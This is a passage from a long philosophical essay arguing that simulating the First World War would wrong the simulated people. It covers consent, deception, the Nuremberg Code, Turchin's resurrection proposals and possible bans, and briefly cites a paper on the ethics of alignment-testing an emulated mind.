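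The forum post *Resurrection through simulation* also replies to the objection from suffering, observing that human beings suffer a great deal, yet very few would rather not exist. If that were true of the simulated Europeans, almost all their lives would have positive scores. People's preference for existing is some evidence that their lives are worth living, but natural selection would favour people who cling to life however bad it is. The men who died of their wounds also never had the chance to look back and judge whether their lives had been worth living.

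The real conscript also had eighteen or twenty years before the war. A conscript who exists only in a simulation that begins in January 1914 remembers those years but never lived them. If he dies at Verdun in 1916, the war takes up most of his life, and his score could easily be negative even if the original man's was well above zero.

### Simulators and parents

A simulator might still ask to be judged by the same standard as parents, since parents also create people who are bound to suffer, and we seldom blame them for it.

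We do sometimes blame parents for having children. Archard's *Wrongful Life* argues that it is wrong to deliberately bring someone into existence whose life we can reasonably expect to be of very poor quality. Steinbock and McClamrock's *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994) accepts that existence rarely injures a child, but argues that a principle of parental responsibility can still make it wrong to have children in extremely adverse conditions.

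How much we blame parents depends largely on what they could have done about the conditions their child is born into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kavka's couple with an enslaved couple who can't escape and whose child is certain to be born a slave. It would be harsh to say that the enslaved couple does wrong by having a child, but Kavka's couple arranges the slavery and takes the money. The simulator of the war is much more like Kavka's couple, and differs from ordinary parents in several ways.

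The most obvious difference between parents and a simulator is that the simulator controls the conditions in which the person lives. A couple who had a son in Lyon in 1896 gave him life, but other people built the machine guns, made the alliances and sent him to the front. Philosophers disagree about whether creating someone is always a cause of the hardships that follow, so there is room to doubt that the parents caused their son's suffering. The simulator undoubtedly causes a simulated soldier's suffering, because the same program creates both him and the shelling.

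The simulator also knows what is coming. The couple in 1896 could expect their son to have illnesses and disappointments, but could not have guessed that he would be under bombardment at twenty. Someone who replays the war knows the day and place of the bombardment, and even someone who runs a variation knows that a war of this kind kills millions, though not which men will die.

Parents also have little power to intervene. The couple could write to their son at Verdun and send him food. Bostrom remarks that simulators would be "omnipotent" compared with the people they simulate, in that they could interfere in ways that break the simulated laws of physics, and "omniscient" in that they could monitor everything that happens. A parent who could stop the bombardment at any moment but let it go on for ten hours would have done something dreadful, however good their reasons for having the child.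 The simulator makes the same choice throughout the war.

Finally, Chomanski compares simulated people to very small children, who depend on someone else for everything they need. Unlike children, who grow up, simulated people may stay in that position all their lives while having the minds of adults. In his example, a genie makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child who will probably have a decent life, and will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the person's moods and personality, or kill them, by pressing a button.

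Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if he lives in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires. In a world of selfish people who enjoy the suffering of others, it would be wrong to accept. In a world like ours the answer is unclear, and depends on what we can expect people to do with such power. The case of the war simulation is much clearer. A faithful simulation requires the simulator to let the shells fall, so we know in advance that the simulator will not use its power to protect the people inside. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, think that anyone with such control over a simulated world would have "the obligations of a god", which the simulator of the war plans from the start not to meet.

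### Consent

Suppose now that the simulator finds a way to spare the ten most miserable people, so that all 100 lives in the war world are worth living. A simulated person might still have a complaint, even if he is glad to exist, because people can wrong those they benefit. In an example James Woodward uses, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent wronged Smith even though the refusal saved his life.

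Creating a simulated person isn't wrong merely because the simulator never asked him. Nobody can agree to their own creation, so if lack of consent alone made it wrong to create people, every parent would have done wrong. The complaint against the simulator has to be about something more specific.

The wrong may lie in the power that simulators have over the people they create, which Chomanski describes as a "nonconsensual imposition of vulnerability". Adults often put themselves at the mercy of others, as when they fall in love or board a plane, but they choose to do so, and seldom give anyone as much power as a simulator has. The wrong may also lie in how simulators use people. A historian who runs the war as an experiment is using the baker as a research subject, and a tour company is using him as an exhibit. Patients can refuse to take part in a medical trial even if the doctors who run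 it once saved their lives.

The simulator also has less excuse than a parent for not asking. It could start the baker in a quiet room, tell him what he is and what the war would be like, and ask whether he was willing to go through it. He would not have agreed to exist, but he could still refuse the trenches. Asking would take little effort, and the simulator could abide by his answer. A surgeon who can't wake a dying patient may reasonably assume that the patient would agree to an operation. It is much less reasonable to assume that a man would agree to something, especially something that is not for his benefit, when the simulator could ask him at any time. Being glad to exist is not a substitute for agreeing. David Velleman says of children that someone who is glad to have been born has not thereby given up a right to decent circumstances.

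If the baker agreed, however, he would enter the war knowing that it was a simulation, and he would not behave as the real man did. To get an accurate history, the simulator would have to erase his memory of the conversation. He might consent to this deception too. But to simulate all of Europe this way, the simulator would need the consent of 450 million people (or of the parents, for the children), and most of them would presumably refuse.

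### Deception

As Pearce points out, a simulator who replays the past presumably knows that it is deceiving the people in it. But not everything those people believe need be false. Bostrom says that a simulated world would be "in some sense 'real'", though not at the most basic level of reality. In a simulated war, for example, barbed wire really does stop the simulated soldiers, and they are right to be afraid of it.

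People in a simulated First World War would be wrong about who is responsible for the war and what it is for. A man who volunteers in August 1914 to protect his grandchildren is mistaken if the simulator will end the simulation in 1920, before he has any. A widow who tells herself that nobody could have saved her husband is also mistaken, because the simulator could have. When a mother prays for her son to come home, someone has the power to bring him back and may be recording her prayer for research.

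Some of this deception goes beyond withholding the truth. In a simulation that starts in January 1914, every adult begins with false memories of a childhood, which the simulator put there. The simulator could also, as Bostrom suggests, edit the memory of anyone who noticed something odd. If a physicist in Zurich worked out the truth in 1917, the simulator could erase the thought overnight, taking away something he knew.

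The simulator hides the truth from simulated people because the simulation would not work otherwise. If the soldiers on both sides knew that a historian had arranged the war, many would put down their rifles, and the result would no longer resemble 1914. The simulator might reply that the truth would only make people unhappy, and the baker's last hours might be worse if he knew that someone was watching and would not help. Parents hide things from children for this reason, but unlike the simulator, they do it for the child's sake.

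A simulation of a peaceful world does not need to deceive its people. They could learn on their first day that they live in a simulation and still have lives at +50. Even if the simulator kept the secret, the deception would be a minor complaint. It is also minor compared with the shelling in a simulation of the war. But a simulation of the war would still require deception if the simulator removed all the pain from the trenches, because people who knew the truth would not behave like the Europeans of 1914.

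## Defences a simulator might offer: knowledge, free choice and bringing back the dead

The objection to simulating the war still depends on its last premise, that the simulator has no sufficient excuse. A historian would probably cite the value of what she learns. Other simulators might borrow the reasons believers give for why God allows evil, or promise a better life after death to the people who suffer.

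### Experiments on simulated people

Suppose a historian simulates the spring of 1917 to find out whether an earlier offer of leave would have prevented the French mutinies. She is experimenting on human beings, and there are rules for such experiments. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and their judgment listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment. *The Nuremberg Code*, as the list is now called, is a foundation of modern medical ethics.

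The Nuremberg judges noted that people defend human experiments by appealing to results that benefit society and that no other method can provide. The historian would say the same, and she might be right about the mutinies. But this is only one of the ten conditions in *The Nuremberg Code*, so meeting it is not enough. She also needs her subjects' voluntary consent, given without deceit and in full knowledge of the purpose and dangers. She must avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering, and must not begin if she has reason to expect that someone will die or suffer a disabling injury.

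A faithful simulation of the war breaks the condition about death millions of times. The judges allowed one possible exception, for experiments in which the doctors are also subjects. The historian could try to use it by filling the trenches with copies of herself and her colleagues, if they all agreed. But the copies would know how the war ended, so she would learn little from them about conscripts who did not.

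The simulator could try to get around the lack of consent by telling each person about the war, getting his agreement, and then erasing his memory of the conversation. Even if everyone agreed, this would break another condition, that subjects must be free to end the experiment when they feel unable to go on. A man who has forgotten that he is in an experiment can't ask to leave it. The simulator could watch for him to reach that point, take him out of the trench, remind him of the agreement and ask whether he wants to continue. But a great many men at Verdun reached that point, and taking them out would change the army she wanted to study.

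The experimenter must also be ready to stop if she has good reason to think that carrying on will injure or kill a subject. Stopping a hospital experiment protects the patient, but switching off a simulation would end or suspend the subject's life along with the danger to it. To meet this condition, a simulator would have to stop the war while keeping the simulation running.

She might answer that the judges were protecting people who existed before the experiment, whereas her conscripts exist only because of it. This argument raises the non-identity problem again, and it is no more convincing here. Doctors who conceived children to test poisons on them could not escape the judges' conditions by pointing out that the children would not otherwise have existed.

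The judges also held that the risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. Preventing a nuclear war matters more than understanding the mutinies, so Saad's forecasters have a stronger case under this condition than the historian. But on the earlier figures, one good estimate of a 1% risk would involve about 500 billion simulated deaths, while the real war would kill about five billion people. Even if the estimate were certain to prevent the war, the research would kill a hundred people for each one it saved. The balance could be better in a civilization with far more people at risk, or if one set of runs prevented many wars. The forecasters would still need consent, because the judges did not waive that requirement for very useful research.

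Someone who cares only about total welfare will find this too strict, since a small simulation might conceivably save a whole civilization. The usual reply is that researchers overrate the importance of their own work, so we are safer if they can't make exceptions for themselves. The same reply applies to simulators, unless posthumans have become much better judges of their own motives.

A much smaller experiment might satisfy the judges. If the historian could re-create a few of the diplomats of July 1914, she could tell them they were simulations, ask whether they would talk through the crisis with her, and let them stop whenever they liked. They would reason differently knowing that nobody would die from their mistakes, so she would learn less than from simulating the full war, though perhaps more than from their memoirs.

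### Excuses made for God

The philosopher Brendan Shea asks what could excuse a less high-minded simulator in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds* (2017). He starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experiences she likes. Most people say they would not plug in, and Shea suggests that this is partly because nothing inside the machine is worth caring about. A user might prefer a virtual world of human-like people whom she could really help. But they would need troubles for her to help with, which leads to a version of the problem of evil:

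1. Any virtual world worth creating, from the user's point of view, contains significant amounts of evil, such as suffering.
2. It is wrong to create such a world when one has the power and knowledge to create one with less evil.
3. The user has that power and knowledge.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that the user would find worth creating.

The creators Shea considers are human, so he does not expect them to make the best possible world, only to use what they know. They may be unable to predict any one person's life, but they can tell that people will be worse off in a zombie apocalypse than in a rich world devoted to art and science. Likewise, a simulator needs no special foresight to prefer the Europe of 1913 to the Europe of 1916.

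Believers often answer the problem of evil by saying that God could not give people free will without letting them do harm. They usually mean a freedom that earlier causes do not determine. Shea points out that a programmer has no evident way to grant or deny that kind of freedom. She can give people autonomy, the capacity to govern their own actions, but autonomous people need not be at war. A simulated gunner may be to blame for the shell he fires, but that does not reduce the blame of the programmer who armed him and put him in a war. She could have simulated more peaceful politics, or people less prone to violence. The excuse is weaker still for a replay, where the gunner has to fire because the original did.

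Shea allows creators some excuses that God lacks. Critics ask why God did not choose a world in which everyone freely does right, or step in whenever someone was about to do wrong. A human creator could not find such a world without predicting every choice in an indefinite number of candidates. She also could not easily write a program to prevent all harm, because it would have to work out from the computer's memory how well each person was doing. A posthuman simulator might manage to write that program, but even she might be unable to find a world in which everyone freely does right, because she might have to run the bad worlds to discover that they were bad. These difficulties excuse only occasional cruelty in a mild world, since a simulator could avoid Verdun without finding a perfect world.

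The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that people can learn, and make choices that matter, only if the world follows simple, regular laws, and that such laws sometimes hurt people through disease and earthquakes. Shea agrees that simulated people need regular laws, but adds that creators also choose the starting conditions and could leave out certain germs and predators. For example, a simulator could omit the 1918 influenza virus without changing any law of biology.

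Another excuse, which Shea takes from John Hick, is "soul-building", the idea that people need hardship to develop their characters. Shea dismisses it in a sentence because he thinks human creators could not design a world that does this. That seems too quick, since a simulated brain that worked like ours would presumably learn from hardship as ours do. There are better reasons to reject the excuse here. A child who dies of influenza at two has no time to develop a character, and the trenches broke many men instead of improving them. A simulation that opens in January 1914 also gives every adult a character shaped by a childhood that nobody lived, so its simulator has already accepted that people can be brave without having earned it.

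Theologians also suggest that God stays hidden because knowing too much about him would limit our freedom. Shea accepts that some simulated people would find the truth about their world deeply troubling, but he thinks creators must give them some way to discover it. He compares this to parents' duty not to deceive their adult children about their genetic history. A faithful simulation of the war could not give the people in it a way to discover the truth.

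A believer can still hope that God will make it up to the victims in heaven, but Shea thinks human creators could not do this. An afterlife of endless pleasure would be another experience machine, which the victims would have the usual reasons to reject. A second world full of worthwhile projects would need new inhabitants, whose suffering would call for a third world, and so on. This regress does not seem inevitable, because the dead could keep one another company. The baker from Lyon could open a shop among people he knew, and nobody would have to suffer to make it worthwhile. But if such a place is possible, the simulator could have put everyone there to begin with. Shea leaves open whether a purpose more important than the user's satisfaction, such as research that benefits other worlds, might justify more suffering. Wanting to help the people of 1914 themselves would be a different sort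 of purpose, and it might explain why they could not start in paradise.

### Rebuilding everyone who ever lived

Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension, proposes a simulation meant to bring back the dead in *You Only Live Twice*. A future artificial intelligence would gather every surviving trace of the past, such as letters, photographs, and DNA from graves, old furniture and soil. It would simulate human history from known starting conditions and steer it towards known results, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. It would store the state of each person's mind when they died. Afterwards it would wake these minds in a second simulation, which might at first look like the afterlife their religion had promised, and gradually teach them what had happened. Turchin and Chernyakov concede in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection* that no way of resurrecting the dead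 is possible yet.

Simulating everyone is more efficient than it sounds. Turchin points out that simulating one person's life already requires simulating parts of the lives of hundreds or thousands of others, and that one piece of evidence can help reconstruct many minds. If we learn that a town had a tower, we know something that every inhabitant knew.

Less evidence survives the further back we go. A conscript killed in 1916 may have left letters, an army medical record and a marked grave, while a shepherd who died of plague in 1348 probably left some DNA at most. Each unknown yes-or-no fact about a person doubles the number of possible people who fit the records, so a hundred independent unknowns leave about 10^30 candidates. Turchin would fill the gaps at random, which would produce typical people of their time, but not the particular people who lived.

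Turchin's remedy for missing information depends on there being many universes. Suppose Bob wants to bring back his friend John, but can't remember whether his surname was Smith or Simpson. Bob lets a quantum event decide. On the many-worlds interpretation, he then creates John Smith in half the branches of reality and John Simpson in the other half. In another universe, exactly like Bob's except that the friend really was Simpson, another Bob does the same. Together the two Bobs bring back both men, and neither man ends up with a smaller share of existence than he had before. If gigabytes of information are missing, the number of random minds needed has about a billion digits. Turchin admits that if there is only one universe, Bob gets an imperfect copy of his friend, and John gets less than he hoped for.

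The shepherd's case shows how little this defence can excuse. A simulated man in his place would live through the plague and watch his children die, yet he would almost certainly not be anyone from our past. The benefit would go to a stranger in a universe we cannot observe, if that universe exists and its simulators do their share.

### The price in pain

Turchin proposes that when pain passes some threshold, the computer should switch off the experience and calculate its effects on the sufferer's mind instead. He sets the threshold high, at agonies such as burning to death that most people never feel, so most people's experiences would be unchanged. He acknowledges that if the computer could calculate the effects of every experience this way, nobody would need to run the simulation. An exact copy of someone therefore has to go through all the suffering again, and a simulator who skips some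 of it gets a less faithful copy. As a compromise, Turchin suggests skipping a night of toothache and choosing at random whether the sufferer decides next morning to pay for an implant.

With the threshold that high, a man trapped in a burning tank would feel nothing, but the cold, fear and grief of the war would remain. A simulator could also leave out a soldier's last hours in a shell hole, since nothing in his later life on earth depends on them. The simulator could store his mind as it was before the shell burst and wake that, and he would miss only the memory of dying. A simulator who makes him feel those hours anyway can't claim they were necessary to bring him back.

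*Resurrection through simulation* argues that even a full replay would be worth the suffering, because a joyful afterlife could make the suffering of one lifetime look small and because people care more about recovering those they have lost than about creating happy strangers. If we simply add up the good and bad years, this may well be right. The war lasted a little over four years. If each year of it is as bad as ten happy years are good, fewer than 50 happy years make up for the whole war, and the afterlife might last for thousands of years.

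A benefit that outweighs a harm does not always excuse it. If a rich man has a stranger beaten and then pays the stranger enough to make him glad it happened, the rich man has still wronged him, because he could have given him the money without the beating. Bringing back the dead through a simulation is closer to surgery, in which the patient can't have the benefit without the wound. This holds only if the person who wakes in the afterlife is the one the simulator set out to save, and if he could not be brought back without the pain.

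The gratitude of the resurrected would not settle whether repeating the war was justified either. Turchin plans to improve their minds and teach them to live in their new world. If they then agreed that the war had been worth repeating, it would be hard to tell how much of their agreement came from those changes and that teaching.

### Whether the right person wakes up

Turchin defends what he calls a copy-friendly theory of identity, on which a copy is the same person as the original if neither could discover from the inside which of them he was, even if they could compare themselves. One commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* objects that copying a brain carries an existing pattern forward, while destroying it and later producing the same pattern by a new process does not obviously do so. The reply there is that a copied mind is a computer file with no label recording where it came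 from, so if two files are identical, nothing in either makes one the real person and the other an impostor.

The reply is reasonable for identical files, but a simulator re-creating a soldier of 1916 has no original to compare with the copy, so Turchin's test has no practical use. Asking the soldier won't help either because, as another commenter notes, a copy remembers whatever its maker gave it to remember. His widow might recognize him, but the simulator made him partly from her letters. Like Bob, she could be satisfied with a man who was not her husband.

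The same commenter asks what we should expect if a copy is only roughly right. Being the same person may be a matter of degree, so that a good copy gives the dead man part of what he would want. If so, the resurrection is worth less as the records get worse, but the person in the simulation suffers just as much.

The defence that a simulation could bring back the dead is weakest where it requires the most suffering. If someone's brain is scanned at the moment of death, the simulator has exact information about them and can wake them without repeating any of their life. For people with no scan, the simulator has to work out who they were from their history, and the less evidence there is, the less likely it is to re-create the right person. There may be some people in between, whose records are enough for a good copy only if they relive the worst parts of their lives, but nobody has shown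 that there are many of them.

Turchin considers the objection that it would be better to create new, happy people. He replies that we do not let the terminally ill die and pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children in their place, because we have bonds with people who have already lived. He cites the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who considered it a duty to our fathers to resurrect the dead. Anyone we brought back would owe the same duty to her own parents, so we would have to bring back everyone. But the terminally ill are alive and need care, while the dead are not suffering. It is also far from clear that duty requires a son to bring back his father if the only way is to put someone who may not be his father through the Battle of the Somme.

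### Copying a man out of his pain

Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, goes further and proposes a way to relieve past pain. He divides a life into "observer-moments", which are single moments of experience. Two of them belong to the same person if the later one includes a memory of the earlier, whatever happened in between. Suppose a conscript is in agony in a shell hole at three o'clock. In the far future, a benevolent superintelligence creates 1,000 minds that remember his agony at three o'clock and find, a second later, that it has stopped. The conscript now has 1,001 next moments, and only one of them is in the shell hole. Turchin applies the self-sampling assumption, the principle that we should reason as if we were a random member of the group of observers like us. On this assumption, the conscript should expect relief with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

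One extra copy per moment would be enough if the superintelligence repeated the process. After ten steps, the chance of still being in the shell hole would be 1 in 2^10 (1,024). Because the superintelligence could not know who had suffered, it would have to do this for every possible mind, and would need help from other superintelligences in other universes.

An earlier version of the idea, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, would have begun by making 1,000 copies of the moment of agony, multiplying the pain it was meant to cure. After readers objected, Turchin revised it so that the copies start with the next moment, when the pain is over. He concedes that his method can't reduce the number of painful moments, but it is meant to give each one a painless next moment.

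The doubtful step is inferring from the conscript's odds that he will be relieved. If his pain lasts ten seconds and the superintelligence adds one copy for each second, ten new people will feel relieved, but there will still be ten seconds of pain in the shell hole. One reader objected that whoever suffered has still suffered, and that making the happy people resemble him adds nothing.

Turchin answers that this reader ties the conscript's identity to one physical brain. But we can accept his theory and still reject the step. He describes the copying as a way to take a person's consciousness out of the place where she is suffering, which suggests that something moves. His theory treats identity as a matter of memory and rules out a soul, so it includes nothing that could move. If nothing moves, all 1,001 next moments continue the conscript's life equally, and one of them is still in agony.

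He could reply that medicine is no different. On the many-worlds interpretation, even an excellent treatment leaves the patient in pain in a few branches, yet we are right to want it. But the treatment makes the branches with pain a smaller part of reality than they would be without it, whereas the copying leaves the suffering in the shell hole just as it was in 1916.

Turchin thinks a sufferer might give the method a 10–50% chance of working, and compares this with cancer treatments that succeed less often. He also warns that a mistake could cause the suffering it was meant to cure, and that the same resources might be used to create much happier people. Even if the method works, it does not excuse anyone for simulating the war, because the revised version creates only the moment after the pain. Someone who believed in it could bring the conscript relief without putting anybody back in the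 shell hole.

### What the dead are owed

A simulator might avoid all the objections about pain by using shadow-people who feel nothing, but that would not satisfy everyone with an interest in the dead. Museums already let visitors question Holocaust survivors who may no longer be alive, through the Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony*. A computer matches each question to the closest answer in a set of filmed interviews. This works because people ask predictable questions, according to a 2025 Longreads essay by an artificial intelligence researcher. The survivors recorded their answers willingly, and the computer adds nothing to them.

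The ethicist Atay Kozlovski and the memory researcher Mykola Makhortykh ask in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) whether generative artificial intelligence should compose new answers in a survivor's name. They use John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's conditions for digital duplicates of people, which do not depend on whether the duplicate feels anything. People must consent to having their duplicates made and used, and the duplicates must do at least some good. Those who talk to one must know that it is a duplicate, its makers must limit the risks, and the occasion must not be one that calls for the real person.

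Testimony, for example, calls for the real person. It is evidence, and giving it is also a moral and political act, because the witness has decided to speak and vouches for what she says. Nobody vouches for a sentence that a program has composed, and Holocaust deniers can exploit the program's errors.

Simulating the dead of 1914 raises the same problems. In August of that year, German troops killed more than 600 civilians in the Belgian town of Dinant, and their commanders claimed that townspeople had fired on them. A variation in which the townspeople did fire would be useful to anyone who wanted to revive that claim. Even an accurate replay would show strangers the private thoughts of people who never agreed to it, as soldiers prepared to shoot them. Clear labels would help keep viewers from mistaking the variation for history, but they would not make the replay less intrusive.

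It is much harder to say who could give permission. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether the next of kin should be able to consent for the dead, given that relatives might use a duplicate to promote a cause that the dead person opposed. Turchin would use shadow-people in place of anyone who had asked not to be simulated. But he adds that we should probably not take a refusal literally, because it makes it relatively more likely that a hostile intelligence will be the one to resurrect the person, reasoning that would discount almost any refusal.

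Some philosophers think the dead have no interests, since nobody is left to harm. If so, simulating the dead of Dinant does not wrong them, but nobody owes them a resurrection either. If they do have interests, some may have wanted to come back and others to be left alone. A simulator who claims to act for their sake has to take both wishes seriously, but in most cases cannot find out which one a person held.

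## Bans and limits on simulating the past

If nothing justifies simulating the war, a civilization might forbid it. Bostrom considers such bans as one way his second alternative, that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations, could be true. He points out that nearly all advanced civilizations would have to judge the practice wrong and also be able to stop anyone who disagreed and had enough computing power to do it.

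### How little a ban could leak

These requirements are strict because a few exceptions are enough to make most people simulated. Take f_I as the fraction of posthuman civilizations in which somebody wants to run ancestor simulations and no law stops them. Let one civilization in ten become posthuman, so that f_P = 0.1, and let each civilization where the ban fails run a million simulations, so that N_I = 1,000,000. The product in the earlier formula is then

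f_P × f_I × N_I = 0.1 × f_I × 1,000,000 = 100,000 × f_I

and f_sim is the product divided by one more than itself.

| Posthuman civilizations where the ban fails | Product | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If a ban on ancestor simulations held in 999 of every 1,000 posthuman civilizations, about 99% of all people with experiences like ours would still be in simulations. To bring that share below 1%, the ban would have to fail in fewer than about one civilization in ten million. If the civilizations that broke it ran a billion simulations each, it could fail in no more than one in ten billion.

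Good policing could also lower N_I. If the authorities stopped every offender after ten simulations, f_sim would be only about 1% even if the ban failed in one civilization in a hundred. But even by the corrected estimate of the computing required, a planetary computer could run more than 60,000 complete histories in a second, so nobody could catch the offender in the act. The authorities would have to control who owned such computers and inspect what everyone planned to run on them. If posthumans were themselves software, that might mean searching people's minds. A civilization could detest ancestor simulations and still decide that preventing them did not justify such measures.

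A ban can be a good policy even if it doesn't prevent every simulation. If it cut the number of simulations of the war from a million to ten thousand, it would spare about 450 trillion simulated people, even though nearly everyone who lived through the war would still be simulated.

### Whether to expect a prohibition

Jenkins thinks a future society will very likely overcome any legal obstacles to historical simulations. Saad is less sweeping but also pessimistic about bans. He gives a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce a ban if large conscious simulations become feasible. He thinks they are only 60% likely to become feasible, so the chance of both is about 3%.

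One of his scenarios illustrates how partial bans could collapse. In 2090, copies of human brains can do any mental work faster and more cheaply than people can. Some jurisdictions ban this labour, for ethical reasons or to protect jobs. Investment moves to places that allow it, the bans become expensive, and opposition shrinks until copied brains do most of the work almost everywhere.

A ban on simulating the past might last longer than a ban on simulated office workers, because a country that banned the workers could lose much of its economy. Banning simulations of the First World War would mean losing some historical research and a few tour companies. Saad's 5% estimate covers all large conscious simulations over only about the next century, and posthumans would have much longer to agree on a ban. Still, if other civilizations had the same odds, bans would restrain about one in twenty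 of them, while the second alternative requires bans or lack of interest to restrain practically all of them.

Other writers expect ancestor simulations to be prohibited. In *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle argues that a civilization able to run them would almost certainly have escaped pain and death, and might think it evil to bring them back. He compares the rules it might adopt with American rules for animal experiments. Committees approve an experiment only if it could yield new information, no alternative would teach the same thing, the knowledge is scientifically and socially important, and the researchers treat the animals humanely. Searle thinks an ancestor simulation would probably pass only the test of new information. Someone fascinated by the Battle of Gettysburg could visit a simulation of it and choose to feel pain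 there, but the simulated soldiers would not need to feel any.

Utopia or Dystopia also responds to Bostrom's point about enforcement. Searle argues that a society unable to stop its members from running simulations it thought deeply wrong would also be unable to control destructive technologies, and so would probably not survive. If he is right, the civilizations that survive tend to be those that can enforce their bans.

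The argument overstates the resemblance between simulations and weapons. A civilization has to stop people from releasing engineered plagues because one release might kill everybody. An illegal simulation of Verdun harms nobody outside the computer, so a civilization could ignore it without endangering itself. A civilization might also survive by spreading over many planets, without controlling what individuals did on any of them. And a civilization that could enforce a ban might not want one. Searle suggests that people willing to create so much suffering out of curiosity would probably destroy themselves for lack of ethical restraint, but many human societies kept slaves for centuries without collapsing.

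Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, starts from Pearce's aim of abolishing all unwanted and unnecessary suffering. A society that adopted this aim would be morally bound not to simulate our era, and might simulate paradises instead. Lyons concludes that our species would then fit the second alternative in the simulation argument, which is that almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations. But he gives no reason to expect other civilizations to adopt Pearce's aim. Some of his fellow transhumanists, who want to overcome human limitations through technology, have told him they might run an ancestor simulation to see where different choices in their own lives would have led. Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, so even people in his own movement disagree about a prohibition.

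### Proposals to stop or delay

Several proposals about artificial minds would restrict ancestor simulations, though that is not their aim. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that those who have them would avoid if they could. Evolution caused one such explosion when it produced animals that suffer, and Metzinger thinks it would be unethical to risk a second.

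Metzinger's proposed ban includes a duty to fund research into suffering. The findings might lead governments to lift the ban early, extend it beyond 2050, or permit only certain kinds of experience. Metzinger admits that the research might produce the first artificial suffering, and that people who want to cause suffering could use its results.

A synapse-level simulation of Europe would break the moratorium. But Jenkins estimates that the technology for historical simulations will become widely available in 2050, the year the moratorium is due to end. Unless governments renewed it, the moratorium would affect ancestor simulations mainly by delaying the research they depend on.

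*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands because it rests on a kind of category error common in discussions of AI. The paper describes his fear as one of "human-like suffering" on a global scale. That prediction is disputable for machines in general, and Metzinger himself thinks their suffering could be quite unlike ours. Human-like suffering is much easier to predict in a simulation that copies human brains, because any suffering in it would be human-like by design.

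*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) argues that a general moratorium on AI research is infeasible for now, because the United States and China are competing, the economic rewards are large, and even a government that wanted a halt has limited power over what happens elsewhere. Metzinger proposes a narrower ban on research that knowingly risks creating consciousness, but as long as nobody knows which systems might be conscious, that ban could still cover much ordinary AI research. A ban on simulating the past would avoid most of this difficulty. The 2023 paper points out that almost all current AI research has nothing to do with copying brains, so AI companies would lose very little if governments forbade them to place copied brains in a simulated war.

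Elamrani views the research more favourably, concluding that artificial consciousness appears both indispensable to scientific progress and inevitable, and that deliberate, responsible effort can steer its development. Conscious machines might help to explain our own consciousness, which is one reason to build some of them, but not to simulate 450 million people, let alone put them through a war.

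Saad and the philosopher Adam Bradley proposed a different approach in 2022, which *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* describes and criticizes. They would shift AI research from machine learning, whose products might suffer without our knowing, to whole brain emulation. Their reasoning resembles Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time. If engineers could in principle turn a human brain into its emulation by such small steps, the same states should come with the same experiences in both. We could then tell when an emulation was suffering and keep it out of situations that cause suffering.

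The plan would forbid a faithful simulation of the war, because the people in it would constantly be in states that we know go with suffering. A simulator could not avoid this by removing the parts of the brain that produce pain, since we could then no longer rely on the comparison with a human brain. But the plan would also speed up the technology that an ancestor simulation needs. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* notes that people might mistreat emulations even if they could tell the emulations were suffering, as they have done with slaves and farm animals. It also doubts that the AI industry would agree to change direction.

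Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, are much more wary of emulation. They imagine a company that builds a mind called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and tests whether she is safe to release. The company deletes copies of her, erases her memories, stages false escapes and bereavements, and adjusts her brain until she behaves. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs it might be doing her, including wrongful creation, destruction, deception and confinement, and conclude that developers should delay building such minds until they can resolve these problems. A simulator of the war would commit most of the same wrongs with less excuse, because the company can argue that an untested Emma might endanger the public, whereas the baker from Lyon is no danger to anybody outside the simulation.

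### What the law protects now

None of these proposals appears to have become law. In 2021 Metzinger wrote that no ethics committee, legal procedure or political party anywhere systematically represented the interests of future conscious machines, and no law in force today seems to protect a simulated person. Laws against murder and assault protect human beings, which courts have always taken to mean biological ones. Federal research rules in the United States define a human subject as a living individual, and a simulator's lawyers would argue that a simulated person is not one. Britain's 2022 animal sentience law covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and their close relatives, so it would not cover simulated people either. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing an artificial intelligence as a legal person. A court might one day decide that a copied human brain is a human being,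 but until then a simulator could probably re-create a war and delete everyone in it without breaking any law made to protect them.

Metzinger's experience suggests why such laws may be slow to come. From 2018 to 2020 he belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He says the group deliberately removed the topic of artificial suffering from the final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought any serious discussion of long-term risks would spoil their marketing.

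### Limits on what happens inside

A government that cannot ban a simulation might still impose conditions on it. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* recommends ranking the options by how much suffering each is expected to prevent, then choosing the highest-ranked one that is feasible. If a ban on simulating a war were infeasible, the next option might be a rule that nobody in the simulation may feel agony.

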